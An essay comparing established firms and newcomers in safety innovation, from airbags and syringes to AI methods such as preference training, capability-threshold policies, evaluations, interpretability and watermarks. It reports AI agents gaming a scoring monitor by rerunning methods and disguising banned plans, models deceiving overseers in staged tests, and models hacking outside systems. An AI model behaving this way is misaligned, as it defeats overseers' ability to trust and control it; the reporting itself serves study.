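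All nine safety innovations went on sale or into use after the war, but incumbents were first in only three. In Chandy and Tellis's sample, incumbents introduced 74 percent of the postwar products. The gap could be due to the small number of cases, but there are also good reasons to expect safety to be different.

Buyers can see the features of a camcorder more easily than they can see safety. Laws also created much of the demand for airbags and flight recorders, while people bought colour televisions without any law. The sample covers only finished products with large sales, so it leaves out components, such as crash sensors, and methods that nobody sells, such as HAZOP. Its closest item to a safety device is a safety razor from 1903. It also excludes small improvements, and Volvo's belt was probably one.

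Deciding who counts as an incumbent is also harder for safety devices. Six of the 64 innovations met a need that no earlier product had met, so Chandy and Tellis treated whatever had done the job before as the previous generation, such as the human answering service that preceded the answering machine. Before the ground-proximity warning, pilots watched their altimeters, so one could call the altimeter makers incumbents or say there were none. Such cases were rare among household goods but are common among safety devices.

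Chandy and Tellis thought they might have understated the role of incumbents, because many incumbents follow soon after a newcomer has shown that a product sells. Similarly, Microsoft supplied memory defences, and Becton Dickinson safety syringes, to far more people than the inventors did.

### The hard-disk estimates

The hard-disk industry is one of the best-documented examples of incumbents falling behind, because a trade directory recorded every manufacturer each year. Igami used it to compile 1,378 yearly observations of individual companies. The industry changed disk size four times. Among major firms, only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next size, and those that did moved about two years after the entrants.

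Igami attributed at least 57 percent of the gap to incumbents' fear of displacing their own sales, up from a minimum of 51 percent in a 2013 draft. Aguirregabiria and colleagues report that adopting the new format cost firms an estimated $0.6 billion to $1.6 billion. Because incumbents paid less than entrants, Igami concluded that some of what researchers had called organisational inertia may have been a rational reluctance to compete with their own products.

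The estimates come from a much simplified model of the industry. Firms of the same type differ only in random costs, decide in a fixed order each year, and all know when the industry will end. Changing the order made little difference to the estimated costs. The result for the opposing force, incumbents' wish to get in ahead of entrants, is less secure. To remove that wish, Igami had to assume that incumbents ignored how entrants would react, and Aguirregabiria and colleagues warn that it is hard to give firms consistent beliefs in such an exercise.

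The 57 percent figure probably overstates the replacement effect for most safety devices. The sale of a 3.5-inch drive usually replaces the sale of a 5.25-inch one, but GM still sells the car when it adds an airbag. Among the nine cases, only the syringes and the chemical substitutes clearly replaced a product that incumbents were already selling. Even there the effect was often weak, because the safer product sold for more.

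Established firms can also research a new technology without developing it for sale. Kapoor and Klueter (2015), in *Decoding the Adaptability–Rigidity Puzzle*, studied established drug companies from 1989 to 2008, when two new kinds of treatment appeared. Monoclonal antibodies suited the companies' usual business because patients take them for years, but gene therapy did not because a patient may need it only once. The companies researched both, but their in-house research led to drug development only for antibodies. Gene therapy moved into development when the companies worked in alliances or bought start-ups, whose scientists kept a say in the decision.

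Chrysler did not pursue its own engineer's work on the airbag, and DuPont shelved the leading CFC substitute for years. Both companies had the knowledge but saw no rule or willing buyer that would create a market for it. The drug companies' managers, by contrast, doubted that gene therapy fitted their way of making money.

### Firm size

Firm size might explain some of the apparent effect of incumbency, so Chandy and Tellis separated the two. The table shows the share of the 53 radical innovations that each kind of firm introduced.

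| | Up to 2,500 employees | More than 2,500 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Nonincumbents | 42% | 11% |
| Incumbents | 17% | 30% |

Small newcomers and large incumbents did well, while large newcomers did badly. This counts against the expectation that diversifying entrants lead, although there may have been few of them. Chandy and Tellis add that firms with more than 2,500 employees never made up more than 0.25 percent of American manufacturers, so large firms' share of innovations was far greater than their share of firms. But one such firm employs as many people as hundreds of small ones, so a fair comparison would also account for employment or research spending.

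The size of innovating firms also depends heavily on the industry. *Sector patterns of technical change* (Pavitt, 1984) found that they were fairly large in chemicals and electronics, and small and specialised in mechanical and instrument engineering. The small firms often worked closely with large ones in industries such as vehicles. In textiles, most new processes came from suppliers.

This matches several of the safety cases. ICI, DuPont and Dow Corning were large chemical companies, Nellcor made instruments, and Allen Breed's small company supplied crash sensors to carmakers. But the match is weak evidence about whether size itself matters, because large and small firms were working on different things. Size seems to have mattered most later, when firms had to make millions of syringes or airbags.

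### Strict regulation

Rules may have mattered more than the kind of firm, as Ashford's work on chemicals suggests. Regulation explains much of how the innovations came into general use, but it explains the earlier stages less well. A rule, or a strong expectation of one, came before the first sale of airbags, voice recorders and many of the chemical substitutes. The other six innovations already worked when the authorities acted.

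Broader studies have found no single effect of regulation on innovation. *Regulation and Innovation Revisited* (Park, Wu and Funk, 2025) compared federal rules with the patents of 1,242 firms between 1994 and 2013. More prohibitions were associated with more innovation in some conditions and less in others, depending on how uncertain the rules were and on the type of innovation. GM's retreat from the airbag during the long delay to the federal rule illustrates the role of uncertainty. The Innovation Research Caucus's evidence review, *Regulation and Innovation* (2025), reports that the effect also varies with firm size and market structure.

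The term "strict regulation" causes some of the confusion because it can mean a rule that requires safety or a rule that requires approval before sale. A safety requirement creates customers, while an approval process costs companies money before they can sell the product. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* examined American approvals of medical devices and found that the first device of its kind took 34 percent (7.2 months) longer to approve than later ones.

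According to *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), a delay of that length adds up to at least 7 percent of the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small firms were less likely to pioneer a new kind of device, probably because they found the delay harder to afford. Clear guidelines from the regulator shortened the delay.

Rogers found in *Regulating the Innovators* that loosening approval rules for devices increased innovation, especially among smaller and less experienced firms, without increasing severe injuries. Strict approval therefore tends to favour incumbents, while a strict safety requirement favours any firm whose product meets it.

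CERRE's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026) recommends ambitious goals with freedom over how to meet them, and warns that weak rules can cost money without changing behaviour. The safety cases support the warning, but they suggest that freedom of method works when the regulator can test the result. Under flexible rules, carmakers chose detachable automatic belts and hospitals chose manual needle shields. The FAA also let manufacturers design their own terrain warnings, but it specified what the system had to do in flight.

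### Experience in a neighbouring industry

Newcomers may succeed because of skills they already have. For *Dominance by birthright*, Klepper and Simons (2000) collected data on every American radio manufacturer and every company that entered the television industry. The more experienced radio makers were more likely to start making televisions. They also innovated more, won larger market shares and survived longer. This agrees with what Methe and colleagues found about diversifying entrants.

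A firm's earlier experience with related technology explains the safety cases better than its size does. Rocket and defence contractors provided the propellants for airbags, and Breed adapted his crash sensor from military fuzes. Dow Corning and General Electric knew silicones before they made insulating fluids. Nihon Kohden made other medical electronics before it made an oximeter. Thomas Shaw, whose firm handled road repairs, is an exception, and so is Hetrick, who took the idea for the airbag from a torpedo but had no company behind him.

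Almost every inventor has a previous trade that can, with some imagination, be called a neighbouring one. Klepper and Simons avoided this problem by naming the neighbouring industry first and then following all of its firms, including those that never made a television. Nobody has done the same for airbags or oximeters. Counting firms can also miss knowledge that moves with a person. Nils Bohlin brought his experience of ejection seats from Saab to Volvo, so a count of firms would credit his seat belt to an incumbent and leave out the aircraft industry's contribution.

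### Weaknesses in the evidence

The nine innovations are well known because most of them succeeded. Chandy and Tellis acknowledge the same limitation in their sample of fairly successful products. Devices that nobody adopted leave few records. When a start-up fails, its invention disappears too, so newcomers look more successful than they were. A large company can drop a project without announcing it, so incumbents may look less inventive or less obstructive than they were.

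Famous cases probably overstate both the share and the success of outsiders' work. In Ashford and Heaton's interviews, most of the recorded responses were minor changes by the regulated industries, and the outsiders' few radical technologies mostly failed. However, the interviews were biased toward established firms.

Much of the history also comes from people with a stake in it. The claim that Volvo's belt has saved a million lives comes from Volvo, and the comparison between two polypropylene plants comes from former ICI staff. Honeywell itself counted the airliners that its warning system rescued. Inventors have an interest too, and journalists often like a story about a lone engineer whom big companies ignored. Independent records have corrected both kinds of account. David Warren's laboratory had letters showing that officials offered to arrange trials of his recorder, and an appeals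 court rejected most of Retractable Technologies' case against Becton Dickinson.

The classifications in the first table also depend on judgements about which cases to include and how to count them. If the table listed the flight data recorder instead of the voice recorder, the inventor would be a professor working for a food company under an American rule. Including the table saw brake would add an outsider and a new entrant, and counting refrigerants and PCB substitutes separately would add an incumbent.

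Nine cases are too few to estimate how often incumbents are the first to sell an innovation. Even if the cases were a random sample, three incumbents among nine first sellers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 70 percent. That range includes the 47 percent that Chandy and Tellis found overall and comes close to their 74 percent for the years after the war.

### What a proper count would need

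A proper count would start from a list that somebody drew up without knowing which devices would succeed. Patents, regulators' dockets and the records of standards committees could all supply one, since they include proposals that failed. A search of patents would probably miss HAZOP, for example, because ICI never sold it. No single source is complete, so researchers would have to combine several lists and keep the failures in.

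Researchers would then record the inventor, the first seller and whoever brought the device into general use, and classify each by what they were selling at the time. Two people should do this separately and compare their answers. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a similar check, in which researchers consulted outside experts on each of 77 cases that the business scholar Clayton Christensen had used to support his theory of why leading firms fail.

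The count of innovations should also be divided by the number of firms that could have made them. If an industry has five established firms and five hundred possible entrants, and each group produces half the innovations, an established firm is on average a hundred times as likely to innovate as a possible entrant. For established firms, Birkinshaw started from a list of those that led the industry before the new technology arrived, which kept the ones that later lost out in the sample. Listing possible entrants is harder, but Klepper and Simons did it for radio makers.

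Counting each innovation once would also give a rarely used alarm the same weight as the seat belt. Where the data allow, researchers could weight each innovation by the injuries it prevented, and divide the credit among the stages according to how much sooner each person or organisation made it happen. Dividing the credit requires guessing what would have happened without each contributor, so different researchers would get different answers.

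Roughly 50 independent cases would be enough to tell a true incumbent share of 50 percent from one of 70 percent. Comparing industries, or cases with and without a mandate, would take several times as many.

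## Who introduced the main AI safety methods

Established firms are harder to identify in AI than in most of the nine safety cases. Google was already a large company when OpenAI started in 2015. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and all three companies now lead the field.

Hardly anyone sold general-purpose language models before OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers in 2020, so at first there were no incumbents that had made a previous generation. When OpenAI and DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, worked together on training from human preferences in 2017, OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory and Google was closer to a diversifying entrant with a search business to protect. By the end of 2022 OpenAI was an incumbent, while Anthropic had not yet released a model. Anthropic was selling one a year later.

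Researchers also moved between these companies. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Paul Christiano, its first author, left OpenAI and founded the organisation where the evaluator METR began. Jan Leike worked on the paper at DeepMind, then joined OpenAI and later Anthropic. Crediting each method to one company hides these moves, just as crediting the three-point seat belt to Volvo hides Nils Bohlin's move there from Saab.

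| Method | Invented by | First used by | How it spread | What pushed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | Academics, then OpenAI and DeepMind | OpenAI | Rivals copied it | Safety research, then better products |
| Training on written principles | Anthropic, with a close precursor at DeepMind | Anthropic | Rivals copied it | The cost and limits of human ratings |
| Policies tied to capability thresholds | METR and Anthropic | Anthropic | Pledges, then an EU code and US state laws | Fear of catastrophe, expected regulation |
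| Independent tests for dangerous capabilities | METR and other outsiders | METR, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Governments set up institutes | Fear of catastrophe |
| Interpretability | Academics | Academics and company researchers | Shared papers, tools and open models | Curiosity, then safety |
| Watermarks | Academics and company researchers | Google, on a large scale | Laws on labelling | Fear of fakes |

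### Training on human preferences

A language model first learns to predict text, which does not make it helpful or polite. In preference training, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they would choose. The developer then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

By 2011, French academics had trained simulated agents from a person's choices between behaviours. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the approach work with large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They taught a simulated robot to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

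OpenAI then applied the method to language. In January 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a preference-trained model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method needed no law to spread because it improved the product in everyday use, whereas seat belts and airbags did little for drivers who never crashed.

Meta collected over 1.4 million human comparisons of answers for the chat version of its Llama 2 model in 2023. That year xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had trained Grok-1 on feedback from people and from an earlier version of Grok. Alibaba used preference training for its Qwen models. In 2023, Stanford researchers published direct preference optimisation, a simpler form of preference training that doesn't need a separate model to score answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its first chat model.

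Preference training may no longer count as a safety innovation, since companies now use it largely to make models more useful. It can also cause harm by teaching a model to flatter. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one.

### Training on written principles

In December 2022, Anthropic published constitutional AI, an alternative to having people judge which answers are harmful. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of written principles, and the developer trains it on the improved versions. An AI model then compares pairs of answers for harm using the same principles. Anthropic still used people to judge helpfulness, but the method needed fewer human ratings, and anyone could read the principles.

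DeepMind used a similar method three months before constitutional AI appeared. It trained its Sparrow chatbot on 23 written rules, but people judged whether Sparrow had broken them. In 2024, OpenAI began teaching its reasoning models the text of its safety rules. DeepSeek named constitutional AI as one of the methods behind its V3 model the same year, so the method had spread from an American start-up to a Chinese competitor within two years.

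Companies can also use written principles to tell the public how a model is supposed to behave. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares company practices and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It reports that Meta has promised to publish a description of intended behavior for each of its most advanced systems, covering honesty, following instructions, accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion. Meta also promised to test how well its models follow these descriptions.

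### AI agents as safety researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents could develop training methods like these. The work came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one failure at a time, such as lying under pressure, flattering the user or obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each agent proposed a method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model on one processor, received a score and tried again.

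The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. If the model started at 40 percent and rose to 70, the method had closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined their scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third would score zero, instead of the 53 percent an ordinary average would give. This stopped the agents from improving one test at the expense of another.

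The agents' best method beat the untrained model on a held-out test for all ten failures, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans closed 20 percent.

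The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers had up to eight hours but could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The check on the models' general abilities could also miss a drop of 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, though each drop was within the margin of error.

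The agents also cheated sometimes. A monitor caught 39 attempts among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in others it disguised a banned plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts.

An established company supplied the agents, but they relied heavily on work published by universities and rival companies. Some 98 percent of their methods against flattery followed an approach that Google researchers published in 2023, and 95 percent of those against power-seeking used preference optimisation, mostly the Stanford version. In a test on flattery, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent when the researchers removed the agents' initial literature review, although this was a single run.

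Only a developer could have run the second experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on a simulated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The best solution used about 2,400 examples, far fewer than Meta's 1.4 million comparisons. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would last through long further training on other tasks.

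### Policies tied to capability thresholds

In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea that a company should decide in advance what to do if its next model is dangerous. The company names the abilities that would be dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it must have before it trains or releases a model with those abilities.

Anthropic worked with METR and published the first such safety policy in September 2023, a week before METR published its general account of the idea. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month 16 companies, including Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety policies. Meta and xAI did so in 2025.

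The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral still had no published policy in June 2026. The three Chinese companies had signed joint commitments in China on areas including incident response and openness about models. Mistral had signed the Seoul pledge.

Parts of these policies have become official rules. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to keep a current safety framework, report to the EU's AI Office on each model's risks and keep records for at least ten years. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish and justify important changes within 30 days. Anthropic now has a separate compliance document that covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which its voluntary policy does not.

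Future of Life Institute reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped the most demanding part of the original idea, their promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a dangerous threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

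General Motors had a similar problem with the airbag, because it bore the cost of going first while its rivals waited. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to companies that don't. So far the new rules mostly require companies to write and publish their plans, which costs much less than pausing.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it. METR, which doesn't sell models, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources, and reported the results in March 2023. Apollo Research, a British organisation founded that year, specialised in testing models for deception. In December 2024 it reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sometimes deceived the people in charge of them in staged situations.

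Governments then began testing models themselves. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), Britain announced a task force on advanced models in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. The British institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. More countries have since set up such institutes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

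None of the three early institutes could regulate companies; they could only publish findings and advise. By contrast, the flight recorder and the ground-proximity warning spread once aviation regulators required them. Araujo and colleagues report that critics worry the institutes' close relations with the industry might affect their impartiality and their work might duplicate that of existing standards bodies.

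Outside testing is far from universal. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 comparison, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for assessing risks, a category that covers internal and external tests. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D−, while Mistral and all three Chinese companies failed. Outside testers also depend on the access companies choose to give them.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model produces the behaviour that tests measure. A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which turns the numbers it receives into one output. Academics were studying what individual neurons respond to by 2009. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) describes experiments at DeepMind in which researchers removed neurons from image networks. Neurons that responded to something recognisable,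 such as cats, were no more important than neurons whose responses were hard to interpret.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used work at OpenAI to argue that researchers could find meaningful procedures in the connections between neurons. But one neuron they studied responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Many researchers, including those at Anthropic, therefore stopped interpreting neurons directly and trained a second model to separate the concepts.

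In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had moved to the start-up Goodfire, argued that this had been largely a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he reports making ordinary improvements to the old image network's design without changing its size or training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 percent.

Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate directions. About 90 percent of these directions had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things because their job had grown over time. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

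The essay describes its claim as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak responses the researcher includes. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it benefits if networks are easy to read. The technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how few neurons a model needs. Keeping roughly the strongest 8 percent of neurons in the tested parts of a different Qwen model made its predictions only 2.9 percent worse.

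inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this last test on 23 open models and found a complication. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number they needed for each piece of text still rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron is easy to understand, explaining one prediction of a large model could take a lot of reading.

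Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme reached a similar conclusion to Cammarata's by a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in one of Meta's Llama models adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel, so its inputs look unrelated but its effect on the output is clear. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of the sampled cases or fewer. This figure and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things, so they support the same general view but don't confirm each other.

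In their second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to use neurons for safety. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had hidden in a model. Most of the methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

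Newcomers could contribute because Alibaba and Meta had released their models for anyone to examine, just as volunteers could build memory defences because the Linux source code was public. The methods also spread through cooperation. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a joint project in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, the non-profit EleutherAI and others reproduced and extended work on tracing how a model reaches an answer. But testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models whose design is secret.

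### Watermarks on AI output

A watermark is a hidden signal that lets software recognise AI-generated material. Engineers were putting hidden signals in digital images in the 1990s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a scheme for text in 2022 while working at OpenAI, and researchers at the University of Maryland published another in January 2023.

The Maryland method uses each word to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" words, then nudges the model towards choosing a green one next. Readers don't notice, but a detector that knows the rule can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person writing 200 words will use about 100 green ones, usually between 86 and 114. A text with 140 almost certainly came from the model. Rewriting the text removes much of the signal.

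Google was the first large developer to use watermarks widely. It launched its SynthID watermark for images in 2023 and later added it to text from its Gemini chatbot. In 2024 it reported that users' ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini answers showed no noticeable loss of quality. OpenAI had a text watermark but did not release it. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that nearly 30 percent of surveyed ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival's product did not.

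Watermarking is one of the few AI safety methods that can make a product less attractive to its users, some of whom want to pass off the generated text as their own. Established companies therefore risked losing sales by adopting it. Google did too, but it also owned a search engine and a video platform that suffer when people cannot recognise fakes.

A rule that applies to all developers removes their fear of losing users to a rival that doesn't use watermarks. The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated output in a form that software can detect. Since September 2025, China has required AI services, including those of Alibaba and DeepSeek, to put labels in file metadata. It encourages watermarks in the content itself but doesn't require them. Meta has added invisible watermarks to images from its AI assistant. The Future of Life Institute still singled out Google DeepMind for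 its "strong watermark protection" in 2026.

### Who publishes safety research

Contributors can also be compared by counting their papers, which may seem fairer than picking six methods. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with leading American universities. Of their 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, 1,178, or about one in eight, were on safety and reliability. The comparison leaves out METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, so it cannot show how much challengers contribute.

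The result also depends on what counts as safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines this question using 69,290 abstracts of papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It checks whether the abstracts mention harm to people, engage with race, and describe harm in the vocabulary of safety or of ethics. About 76 percent of the papers came from machine-learning conferences and only 2.5 percent from conferences on ethics and society. A study of racial bias in a hospital's software could reduce harm without using the word "safety", so a narrow definition may favour the companies that popularised the term.

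Counts also need to allow for the field's growth. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted 1,898 papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025. The number of safety papers there could have risen 2.8-fold while their share stayed the same.

Counting conference papers also misses much of the work. Anthropic published its August and November studies on its own website, and Goodfire published its results the same way. Companies have reasons to keep their most valuable research private. A count also gives the 2017 work on preferences the same weight as a paper nobody used. Anthropic hosted the fellows who wrote the August and November studies, so a count could reasonably credit those studies to the company or to outsiders.

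### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute grades what companies do instead of what they publish in journals. Its 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven independent experts read the evidence and graded each company against fixed standards. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then across the six areas. The table compares the results with those of the institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), on a scale where 4 is an A.

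| Company | 2024 score | 2026 score | 2026 grade | Published threshold policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 1.11 | 0.88 | D− | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.75 | 0.65 | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | 0.47 | F | No |
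| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | No |

The three leading companies score highest, but none gets above a C+. Mistral and xAI are young companies with failing grades, so being a challenger does not make a company careful. Scores from the two years are only roughly comparable because the institute changed its indicators and some of its reviewers.

The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on what companies disclose and cannot check most of their claims. A secretive company with good practices and a careless one may therefore look alike. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Reviewers could also weigh the indicators as they liked, so two of them could grade the same company differently on the same evidence.

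The institute's own campaigning creates another problem. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but a company could lose marks on both for disagreeing with the institute that grades it.

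Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much companies disclose, drew similar objections. EleutherAI, which releases open models, argued that the index rewarded changes that are easy to make on paper and was biased against openly released models. The Future of Life Institute's index has an indicator for supporting outside safety research, which includes giving researchers access to models. Its reviewers gave Meta and Alibaba an F in that area, even though the neuron studies from Goodfire and Anthropic relied on Meta's and Alibaba's open models.

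## Whether AI safety depends on the leading developers or on challengers

The three companies with the strongest AI models got the best safety grades from the Future of Life Institute, but none got above a C+. The ranking supports the case for trusting the leading developers, but people who trust their challengers can point to the low grades. Others think rules matter more than the type of company.

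### The case for the leading developers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger from AI depends on the choices its builders make, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Many organisations can build powerful AI, so a careful company can lower the total risk by joining them, publishing its safety methods and setting an example.

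Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it works partly through recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his account, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish threshold policies within eight months of Anthropic's. Standards can also fall together, as they did when companies weakened their promises to pause.

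Amodei admits that a company does more to raise other developers' standards when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Leading developers also have the models that safety researchers need to study and the computing power to study them. Only Anthropic could test its automated researchers' training data on an unreleased version of Claude. If AI agents do more of the safety research over time, the company with the best agents will have a growing advantage, provided it uses them for safety work.

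Finally, the leaders have the most to lose. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. If a court ordered a company worth $2 trillion to pay for $300 billion of damage caused by its AI system, the company would lose the full $300 billion. A start-up worth $5 billion would go bankrupt after losing $5 billion, and its victims would bear the rest. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. A disaster that cost more than $2 trillion would make the leaders judgment-proof too, so the argument favours them only for smaller disasters.

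### The case for challengers and outsiders

A company with a lot to lose may also avoid safety measures that would drive customers away, which may be why OpenAI has not released its text watermark.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives other reasons why frontier developers spend too little on safety research. They pay the costs up front, they are competing for market share that may decide which of them survive, and their rivals benefit from the results. Suppose a safety method costs 50 to develop, and once one company develops it, five companies including the developer can use it and gain 20 each. The method would be worth 100 to the industry, yet no company would pay 50 to gain 20. The Race to the Top relies on rivals copying published methods, but the easier a method is to copy, the less its developer gains from paying for it, unless customers or recruits reward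 the company for going first.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for a slowdown. Karpf expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they hinder it. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

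These are good reasons to distrust the leaders, but not to trust commercial rivals such as Mistral and xAI, which got failing grades. Karpf wants the government to enforce rules and does not rely on new competitors for safety. There is a stronger case for trusting outsiders that do not sell models, such as universities and METR, because they lose no sales when they report bad news.

### The case for rules

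Some of the strongest arguments for AI regulation come from a leading developer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares advanced AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposes a regulator like the FAA. Outside testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

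Anthropic had earlier asked only for laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Early American rules on flight recorders give this some support, since they failed for lack of suitable equipment. But the airbag rule also came before carmakers were ready, and it eventually put airbags in every car.

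Trout proposes that the government require frontier developers to buy insurance against catastrophes. An insurer can inspect companies, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them. But a company may take less care once an insurer pays for its accidents. Trout concludes that insurance could still reduce harm if one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, concentrated on disasters. The rule would have to stop each company from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research. Harvard's malpractice insurer helped make anaesthesia safer in a similar way, but it had years of claims to study.

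### How weaker safety pressure can help an entrant

Pressure for safety can also affect which companies are able to compete. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models a market in which one company already sells an AI model and another wants to enter. Each company labels some of its training examples with the answer that performs best and the rest with the safest answer, then fits a linear regression to all of them.

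A company damages its reputation if its answers are too far from the safest ones, and the incumbent has to stay closer to them because the public and regulators watch it more carefully. Users choose whichever model performs best. The researchers calculate how many examples the entrant needs to match the incumbent.

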